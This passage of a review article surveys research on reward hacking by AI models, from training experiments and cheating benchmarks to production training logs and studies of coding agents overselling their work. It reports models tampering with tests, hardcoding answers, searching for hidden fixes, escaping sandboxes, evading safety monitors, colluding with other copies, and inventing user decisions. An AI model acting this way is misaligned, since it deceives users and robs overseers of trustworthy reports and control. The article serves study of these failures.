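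Yudelson and Ivanov also report that the UK's AI Security Institute used open models to reproduce Anthropic's experiment. The models hacked consistently, but their rates of misalignment were inconsistent and mostly low. Together, these results suggest that cheating on tests can lead to wider misalignment but often doesn't, and nobody has yet identified the conditions that determine whether it does.

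### Giving the model a character first

Companies usually train a model to follow written principles, and this might stop it from learning to hack. Khursheed and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on GPT-OSS 20B. They wrote a constitution with five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on sample answers, and finally with rewards from a judge model that checked the answers against the constitution. The model then hacked less on tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, but not on a set of real software bugs with impossible tests.

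The models were then trained with reinforcement learning in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable environments. The ordinary GPT-OSS 20B's hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on contest-style problems whose tests contradict the task. The character-trained versions also learned to hack. Devoting about a quarter of each update to questions about the constitution didn't reduce hacking on these problems, although some of the questions were about not gaming a metric. A model can evidently learn to answer questions about cheating correctly in conversation while also learning to cheat in a coding environment.

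Character training kept some of its effect. On the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, which are short and mostly unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the ordinary model. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in all the models, as it had in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment.

Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%, but after 120 updates the two rates were about the same. The character-trained models seem to have kept their rules but learned to argue that they didn't apply. This reasoning preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

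The study covers one fairly small model, with one round of character training per constitution. Every coding environment was hackable, so the models had much more opportunity and incentive to cheat than in a typical training run. The constitution questions were also single exchanges, and rewarding good conduct within the coding tasks might have worked better.

### Eighty real environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a much larger model. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments. In each, either a model had already cheated during an actual training run or reviewers had found a way to cheat.

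The trained model strongly pursued high scores and would take harmful actions to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted computing environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much.

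The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the added training caused the change. Training a second model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would show more clearly whether the loopholes were responsible. The announcement gives no rates. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the trained model may have responded partly to unrealistic details. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or even of the incidents that led to the study.

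This model misbehaved to get a score, whereas the 2025 paper described generally malicious behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also changed their behavior mainly where they could see or guess how a task would be scored. The difference matters because a model that acts to get high scores can behave very well in any test that rewards good behavior.

### Does the model follow the grader or the user?

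Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a model that aims to help its user from one that aims to please its grader, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

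They used a harmless choice of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks stating that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

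grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the user would have a negative gap. The experiment needs two copies because reading about comprehensions might be enough to make a model use them more often. To control for this, both copies read about both styles.

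Højmark and colleagues decided against putting the grader's preference in the prompt, although that would have been much simpler. They reasoned that a capable model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. They give examples of models doing this.

They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The copies often sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, and generally did so more as training went on. When the documents instead set users, the leadership and an invented EU law against one another, the gaps between them changed much less. The trend is therefore unlikely to be just a result of later copies absorbing documents better.

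The researchers then tested honesty in a simulated coding job. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
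| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late copy was therefore very honest when it believed that honesty would score well, and it usually broke its promise when it believed otherwise. Both of the early copy's rates were well below its rate before it read any documents, probably because reading so much about honesty made it more honest in general. That makes the individual rates harder to compare, but the increase in the gap is large.

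A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes checks on the method. The researchers trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the favored party each time on short Python tasks. They also measured versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to hack, apparently the ones from Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. The mean gap for GPT-OSS rose from 33 to 86 points, while Kimi, the weaker hacker, changed far less. If these are the same models, learning to hack made GPT-OSS much more responsive to graders without making it broadly malicious.

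The method depends on documents changing what a model believes, and implanted beliefs can have unexpected effects on later learning. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed that belief even under hostile questioning, but after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Højmark and colleagues measured behavior right after the document training, with no further reinforcement learning, so this problem affects their results less.

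### Hints, chosen environments and missing safeguards

A common objection to all these experiments is that researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn, in some cases by giving the models hints. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without hints. But models can learn to hack without them, as they did in experiments by Yudelson and Ivanov and by Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues left hints out because models in real training often start hacking without any. The objection is more serious for the claim that hacking leads to broad misalignment. The strongest evidence for that claim comes from models that had learned about the hacks from prompts or documents, and the best test without hints found almost no misalignment. Hints alone probably don't cause the misalignment, however, because Jose and Stastny saw no increase in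 misalignment when models never learned to hack.

The environments may also be unrepresentative. Tests that contradict the task can leave a model unsure what to do, so what looks like cheating may be an attempt to follow confusing instructions. To avoid this, Wong and colleagues designed their loophole so that a correct program always earned full reward. They argue that developers could easily leave the same loophole open by mistake if they load the test function before the model's code. Khalifa and colleagues argue that o4-mini produced the cheats in their data unprompted, and that models in real training runs have also had access to their test files. They acknowledge that some developers hide the tests, which would prevent these particular cheats.

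Anthropic chose its 80 real environments because they were hackable. By comparison, a review of its production environments flagged just over 10% for faults of any kind. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples, and doing the same with hackable environments would show how much exposure it takes to change a model's behavior elsewhere.

Many of the models also lacked safeguards that a finished product would have. The copies of o3 had received no safety training, and Anthropic's public models behaved much better than its deliberately corrupted one. Højmark and colleagues reply that safety training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims. Their experiments don't test this because they included no safety-trained version of o3. The 2025 Anthropic paper partly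 supports their argument, because ordinary safety training improved the model's behavior in chat but left problems in agentic work.

Researchers may also publish successful demonstrations more readily than failures. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post writes that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking failed and were never published. If so, the published record would overstate how often hacking leads to broad misalignment, though this wouldn't undermine the controlled comparisons in the successful experiments.

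## Trials of finished models that are given a chance to cheat

The researchers in the last section trained models themselves, in environments with a loophole they knew about. Other groups test finished commercial models by giving them tasks with a way to cheat and counting how often the models cheat. These trials involve no training, so a model gains no reward by cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that a model that cheats anyway probably learned to do so in training on similar tasks.

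The rates depend heavily on how a trial decides what counts as cheating, so figures from different trials don't belong in one ranking.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Cheating is easiest to recognise when honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradict the instructions. In the paper's example, the tests for a function that checks for primes assert that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails, and a program can pass only through a trick such as a special case for 7. The prompt told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model's cheating rate is the share of these tasks that it passes.

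The one-off version of a task changes the expected output in a single test, for example from 4 to 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the team discarded any altered task that the maintainers' fix or an empty patch still passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench contest problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including objects that compare as equal to anything and functions that count how often they have run and change their answer accordingly.

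Some of this cheating may happen because models have no good way to give up. In the standard setup, the software kept reporting failed tests for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the session by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

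### Tests that the model can't see

For larger jobs, researchers can hide some of the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

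gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

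Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent may build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together, and most programmers would call that a bug.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, examined such gaps by hand. They placed 154 hard contest problems in folders where the agent could read and edit the tests, except for up to ten per problem that they kept hidden. They compared three ways to detect cheating: the hidden tests, an alarm for changes to the test files, and judge models that read the final program. People then reviewed the programs flagged by at least one method.

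Nine of the problems had faulty tests. On the other 145, the team ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three agents produced nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were rough approximations, and two were clear cheats. Comparing visible and hidden test results missed three other cheats, because two failed both sets of tests and one passed both.

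The judge models did much better on clear cases. The file alarm caught real tampering but also flagged Gemini for deleting the test files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. The study can't show how much cheating all three methods missed, because people checked only a sample of the programs that none of them had flagged.

The cheating rate also depends on whether heuristic solutions count as cheating. On the 145 sound problems, Claude Sonnet 4 stored the test answers 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of the time, it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for large ones. They classify this as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. Counting it would raise Claude's rate from about 2% to 23%, but GPT-5's only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

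On the nine faulty problems, where the tests rejected valid answers, GPT-5 stored answers four times and Claude three times. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase fits the results from impossible tasks.

### Shortcuts within reach

Hidden tests show whether a program works but reveal little about how the model produced it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded every command and file access on tasks that a model could complete honestly. In one, the model has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. A nearby folder that the instructions don't mention contains the grader's list of answers. In one run, o3 found the list and copied it in two steps. Another task requires a trained model and a report on its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty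 one along with invented accuracy figures.

Software with fixed rules labels such runs as exploits, even when the final answer is right. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand, disagreed with three of the 50 exploit labels, and found no exploits among the 50 unlabelled runs.

The table shows eight of the 13 models. The hard versions of the tasks have more data and tighter limits but offer the same shortcuts.

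| Model | Tasks completed | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models used more shortcuts on the hard versions. Exploits also became more common when the models had to complete several tasks in a row. They rose sharply at chains of five, the shortest chains that include a task whose result the model can't check for itself.

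DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on sample answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 12 to 15 points higher in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that the later training caused the gap, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of missing the training on sample answers, which might have discouraged shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero, so reinforcement learning combined with other training doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate.

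The small differences aren't very reliable. Each family had ten runs of a six-step task, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Some of the reported family rates are as low as 0.3%, so they can't be simple counts. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is too large for this to explain.

### Reading the transcripts

Reviewers can also check the full record of a session for anything suspicious, which lets them find cheats that nobody planned for. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a language model review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's version history.

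Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it passed) but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without them. The copied fixes also help explain how a model could pass 87% of a benchmark in which OpenAI's reviewers judged about 30% of the tasks broken.

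Some of this copying may not have been dishonest. A programmer who found that someone had already fixed the bug would normally use the fix, and Jain agrees that some evaluations should allow it. The 63% figure is strong evidence that the benchmark score was misleading, but weaker evidence that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with the answers removed. Gui deleted the later history, cut off the network and made the files read-only, then recorded whether the models searched for an answer anyway. The mildest offence was looking for later versions of the code. A more serious one was searching for deleted versions in the internal storage of Git, the software that keeps a project's history. The most serious was searching the rest of the disk for hidden tests or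 a newer copy of the program.

Nearly every model searched at some point, mostly on the harder tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark whose makers might have left the fix behind, then checked the history, the network and the disk. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, because the searches followed similar sequences and could not have succeeded here, but the study didn't look at training. Some of the searches may have been innocent, since Gui counts listing the computer's installed source code as part of the most serious offence, and a programmer might do that to understand a bug.

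Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was a search of the installed packages during a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. In Cursor's review, however, the same model looked up the published fix in 57% of its attempts when it had web access, which makes Gui's conclusion hard to accept. Opus may treat a public fix as fair to use but not be inclined to search a closed machine for one. A model's rate in one setup doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

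The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed cybersecurity tests, in which a model breaks into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model looked for such actions in the transcripts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates from July 2026, based on 475 runs per model:

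| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. In one session, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

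The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it afterwards, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Thaman found that models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, but those were older models working on different tasks. Models used as judges also miss many cheats when the work is complicated. On the impossible tasks, where every pass is a cheat, they caught 86–89% on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

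Missed or misclassified cheats can make a model's ability impossible to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model on its standard setup. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

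| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates it. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks and widens the uncertainty range to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

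### Asking the model not to cheat

In 2025, METR tested whether models cheat because nobody has told them clearly enough not to. It used o3, which had cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the scoring code. On one task in the second set, o3 cheated in every run.

METR asked o3 to speed up a model-training program, added different instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

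In at least some of these cases, the model is unlikely to have misunderstood what the user wanted. On another task, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it and disabled part of the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. People paid to attempt METR's tasks could also have cheated, but METR knows of only one who did so in a similar way.

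Other wording has worked better. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated the test and found that o3 cheated in ten of ten runs. Clearer rules didn't help, but a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three of ten runs. The sample is tiny, though a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The warning may have worked because it lowered the expected score from cheating, while a plain request only expressed what the user wanted.

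Strict instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect varies between models and tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on their conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four prompts told the model not to modify the tests, but under the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. Under that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under a strict prompt and 66% under a looser one.

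### Do abler models cheat more?

The trials give conflicting answers.

| Source | What counts as cheating | Relation to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Abler models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Jain | Retrieving a known fix | The effect on scores grows with newer Claude models, with no such growth for GPT models |
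| AISI | Breaking the rules or leaving the task's scope | No clear trend |
| Gabor and colleagues | Storing answers or changing the tests | No significant trend over time, but a fall among Claude reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones | Weaker models have larger gaps |

Part of the disagreement comes from how cheating is defined. On an impossible task, only a successful cheat counts, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest, which tends to make more capable models look worse. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests tends to make weak models look worse, because they write more bugs and every bug that only the hidden tests catch adds to the gap.

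Cheating rates also depend on task difficulty. A stronger model solves more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so its rate can fall even if it is just as likely as a weaker model to cheat on the tasks it can't solve. Gabor and colleagues warn that the cheating may have moved to harder problems. Thaman's results support this, since even the two models that never cheated on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on the hard versions.

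Difficulty can't explain Cursor's results, though. Without access to the answers, Claude Opus's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 76.1% in version 4.6 to 82.0% in version 4.8. Open access added 0.3 points to version 4.6's score and 9.1 to version 4.8's. At lower effort settings, version 4.8 gained only about four to five points, so working longer may lead a model to look for answers in more places.

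Developers' training methods probably affect how often models cheat more than ability does. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never used a shortcut, while o3 did so 11.8% of the time. AISI also attributes much of the variation in its results to training. Ability may have more effect on how models cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that exploits now involve more steps and more complicated ones.

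### The figures for December 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs each new model through 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat on an ordinary job. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average share of runs in which a model cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker's launch in December.

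| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal connects these behaviors with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

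The estimates are rough because they come from only 25 scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the difference between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Low rates could mean that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are more inclined to do the job properly, or that they have learned which kinds of cheating people check for. METR raised the second possibility before the latest figures appeared, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI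 had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct.

Sol's remarks about being tested are ambiguous in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that Sol's output mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's did. Sol may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them just as often but mentioned them less.

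Keeping the scenarios private prevents models from memorising them, but a developer can still train against the same kinds of cheating. That training might teach the model to work honestly in general, or only to avoid those kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model than GPT-6.2, warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI revised the card in September to state which of its alignment tests it had built after training, because a test that resembles the training is weak evidence of how a model will behave in new situations.

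A low rate of cheating can be misleading. In the o3 experiments described in the last section, the late copy's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Researchers could run similar experiments on the models with the lowest rates. If the rates stayed low whatever the models believed about the grader, better motives would be a much more convincing explanation for them.

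## Records from real training runs and products

Companies keep logs of their training runs and how people use their products. These logs record cheating and other odd behavior that nobody set out to produce. They are harder to interpret than experiments because several things usually change at once in a real run.

### Shortcuts in a training log

The Qwen team had an automated reviewer check Qwen-Turbo's rollouts on real software bugs for seven suspect behaviors. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 59.99% of rollouts passed the tests. The last column of the table is calculated from that figure and the other two columns.

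| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Passed, with the behavior | Passed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 63.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | 60.3% |
| Changing the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% | 61.7% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | 59.9% |
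| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 59.4% |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 60.5% |

The figures don't show that fitting code to the visible tests backfires or that copying a solution works, because the policy chose when to do each. Models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and a stuck model is likely to fail anyway.

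Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and overfitting to the visible tests raises the chance of passing by ten percentage points on both.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that overfit | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Passed, with overfitting | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Passed, without it | 80% | 20% | 59% |

Overfitting helps on every task, but it looks seriously harmful in the combined figures because most of it happens on hard tasks. GRPO would reinforce the overfitting because it compares attempts at the same task. The Qwen team takes the low success rates as a sign that cleaning up the environments made known shortcuts less advantageous. That may be right, but it can't be inferred from these figures, and the team gives no matching figures for environments it hadn't cleaned.

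The 72.34% for retrieved solutions could overstate or understate how much a published fix helps. The policy can only find a fix when one is within reach, and those tasks may be easier for other reasons, such as coming from well-known projects. The figure would be too low, however, if the policy looks for a fix only after failing to solve the task itself. Comparing attempts at the same task would remove the differences between tasks, but in some attempts the policy would still have searched only after getting stuck. A proper measurement would require blocking access to published fixes in a random half of the attempts.

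Not everything in the table is cheating. In one of the team's examples of test tampering, the agent noted that it wasn't supposed to change the tests and wrote a separate test file to reproduce the bug, as many programmers would. Searching a project's history is also normal work unless the history contains the answer. One rollout can show several of the behaviors, so adding the shares wouldn't give a total cheating rate.

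Even so, the team thought retrieval was enough of a problem to need a monitor, which the next section covers. Blocking one method doesn't always work. Rogero describes an earlier Qwen project in which the team blocked certain GitHub actions and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

### Three days of training thrown away

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic traced this to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

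An honesty reward could have this effect if the judge deducts points when a reply leaves out a limitation but not when it adds a pointless warning. A model that has written a correct prime-number function then scores highest by adding that the function may be slow, may contain errors and should be tested. Each warning is defensible, but together they make it harder for the user to spot one that matters.

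A test suite would catch neither habit, since comments and caveats don't change what a program does. Anthropic found both in time to go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned them, change the environments, and resume training. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic noticed the tendency to hack rewards only late in training.

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic built more monitoring tools and eventually an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to decide about each one the review flagged. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make the training logs less useful as evidence.

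In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, and the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The review flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic let these back into training only after repairs.

The 10% figure doesn't measure how many of the environments a model could cheat in, or how often a model did. Some faulty environments escaped the review, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects its quality control prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with 80 hackable environments makes this plausible, but nobody ran the same training without the quality control.

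Rogero describes a case at OpenAI that took much longer to discover, drawing on a talk that two speakers gave in August 2026 about the Hugging Face incident. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software. They used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced the models' habit of looking for exploits together. That would follow if the exploits raised their scores, but Rogero gives no measurement of the effect.

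### What coding agents tell their users

A test-based reward scores the code, but the user often reads only the agent's summary of it. In August 2026 the AI research group Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from Transluce's staff, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions that open-source developers had left in public projects.

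The study measured two behaviors:

- **Overselling** means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, when an accurate report was easily available. Saying that the tests pass without having run them is an example.
- **Monitor evasion** means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a required review.

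Transluce called a case severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. While developing the rubric, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every "severe" rating, and people reviewed the disagreements.

| Behavior | SWE-chat, any | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any | Transluce, severe |
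|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In another case, an agent removed the rule requiring approval for changes to a project's main branch, merged its own work and put the rule back.

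The 34.7% sounds worse than it is. A session counts if it contains a single overstatement, even one that concerns a side issue or that the agent later corrects. If an agent makes 20 independent claims in a session and oversells 2% of them, about a third of its sessions will count. The milder cases include an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page. It had written the link and put the page online, so it had good reason to think the link was there.

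Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The two groups had different users and tasks, so neither rate describes coding agents in general. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, 41 in all, came from one user, whose unusually detailed review rules gave the agents more rules to break. Without those cases, the severe rate would be roughly 1%.

The sessions can't be used to rank models either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 oversold in 34.5% of its SWE-chat sessions and Opus 4.7 in 17.4%, but there were 3,741 sessions with Opus 4.6 and only 46 with Opus 4.7. People also use different models for different jobs.

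The judge probably missed some cases, since leaving out bad news is harder to detect than stating something false. It may also have counted some shortcuts that users were happy with. In one project, the agent repeatedly overrode branch protection and the user kept giving it work.

The study didn't cover training, so it can't show that a reward caused any of this. Reinforcement learning could well encourage overselling if a judge or a user scores the final message without checking the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes overselling by coding agents. Its author warns that his own use probably makes these problems more common and more visible, because he gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

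### The flattering update to GPT-4o

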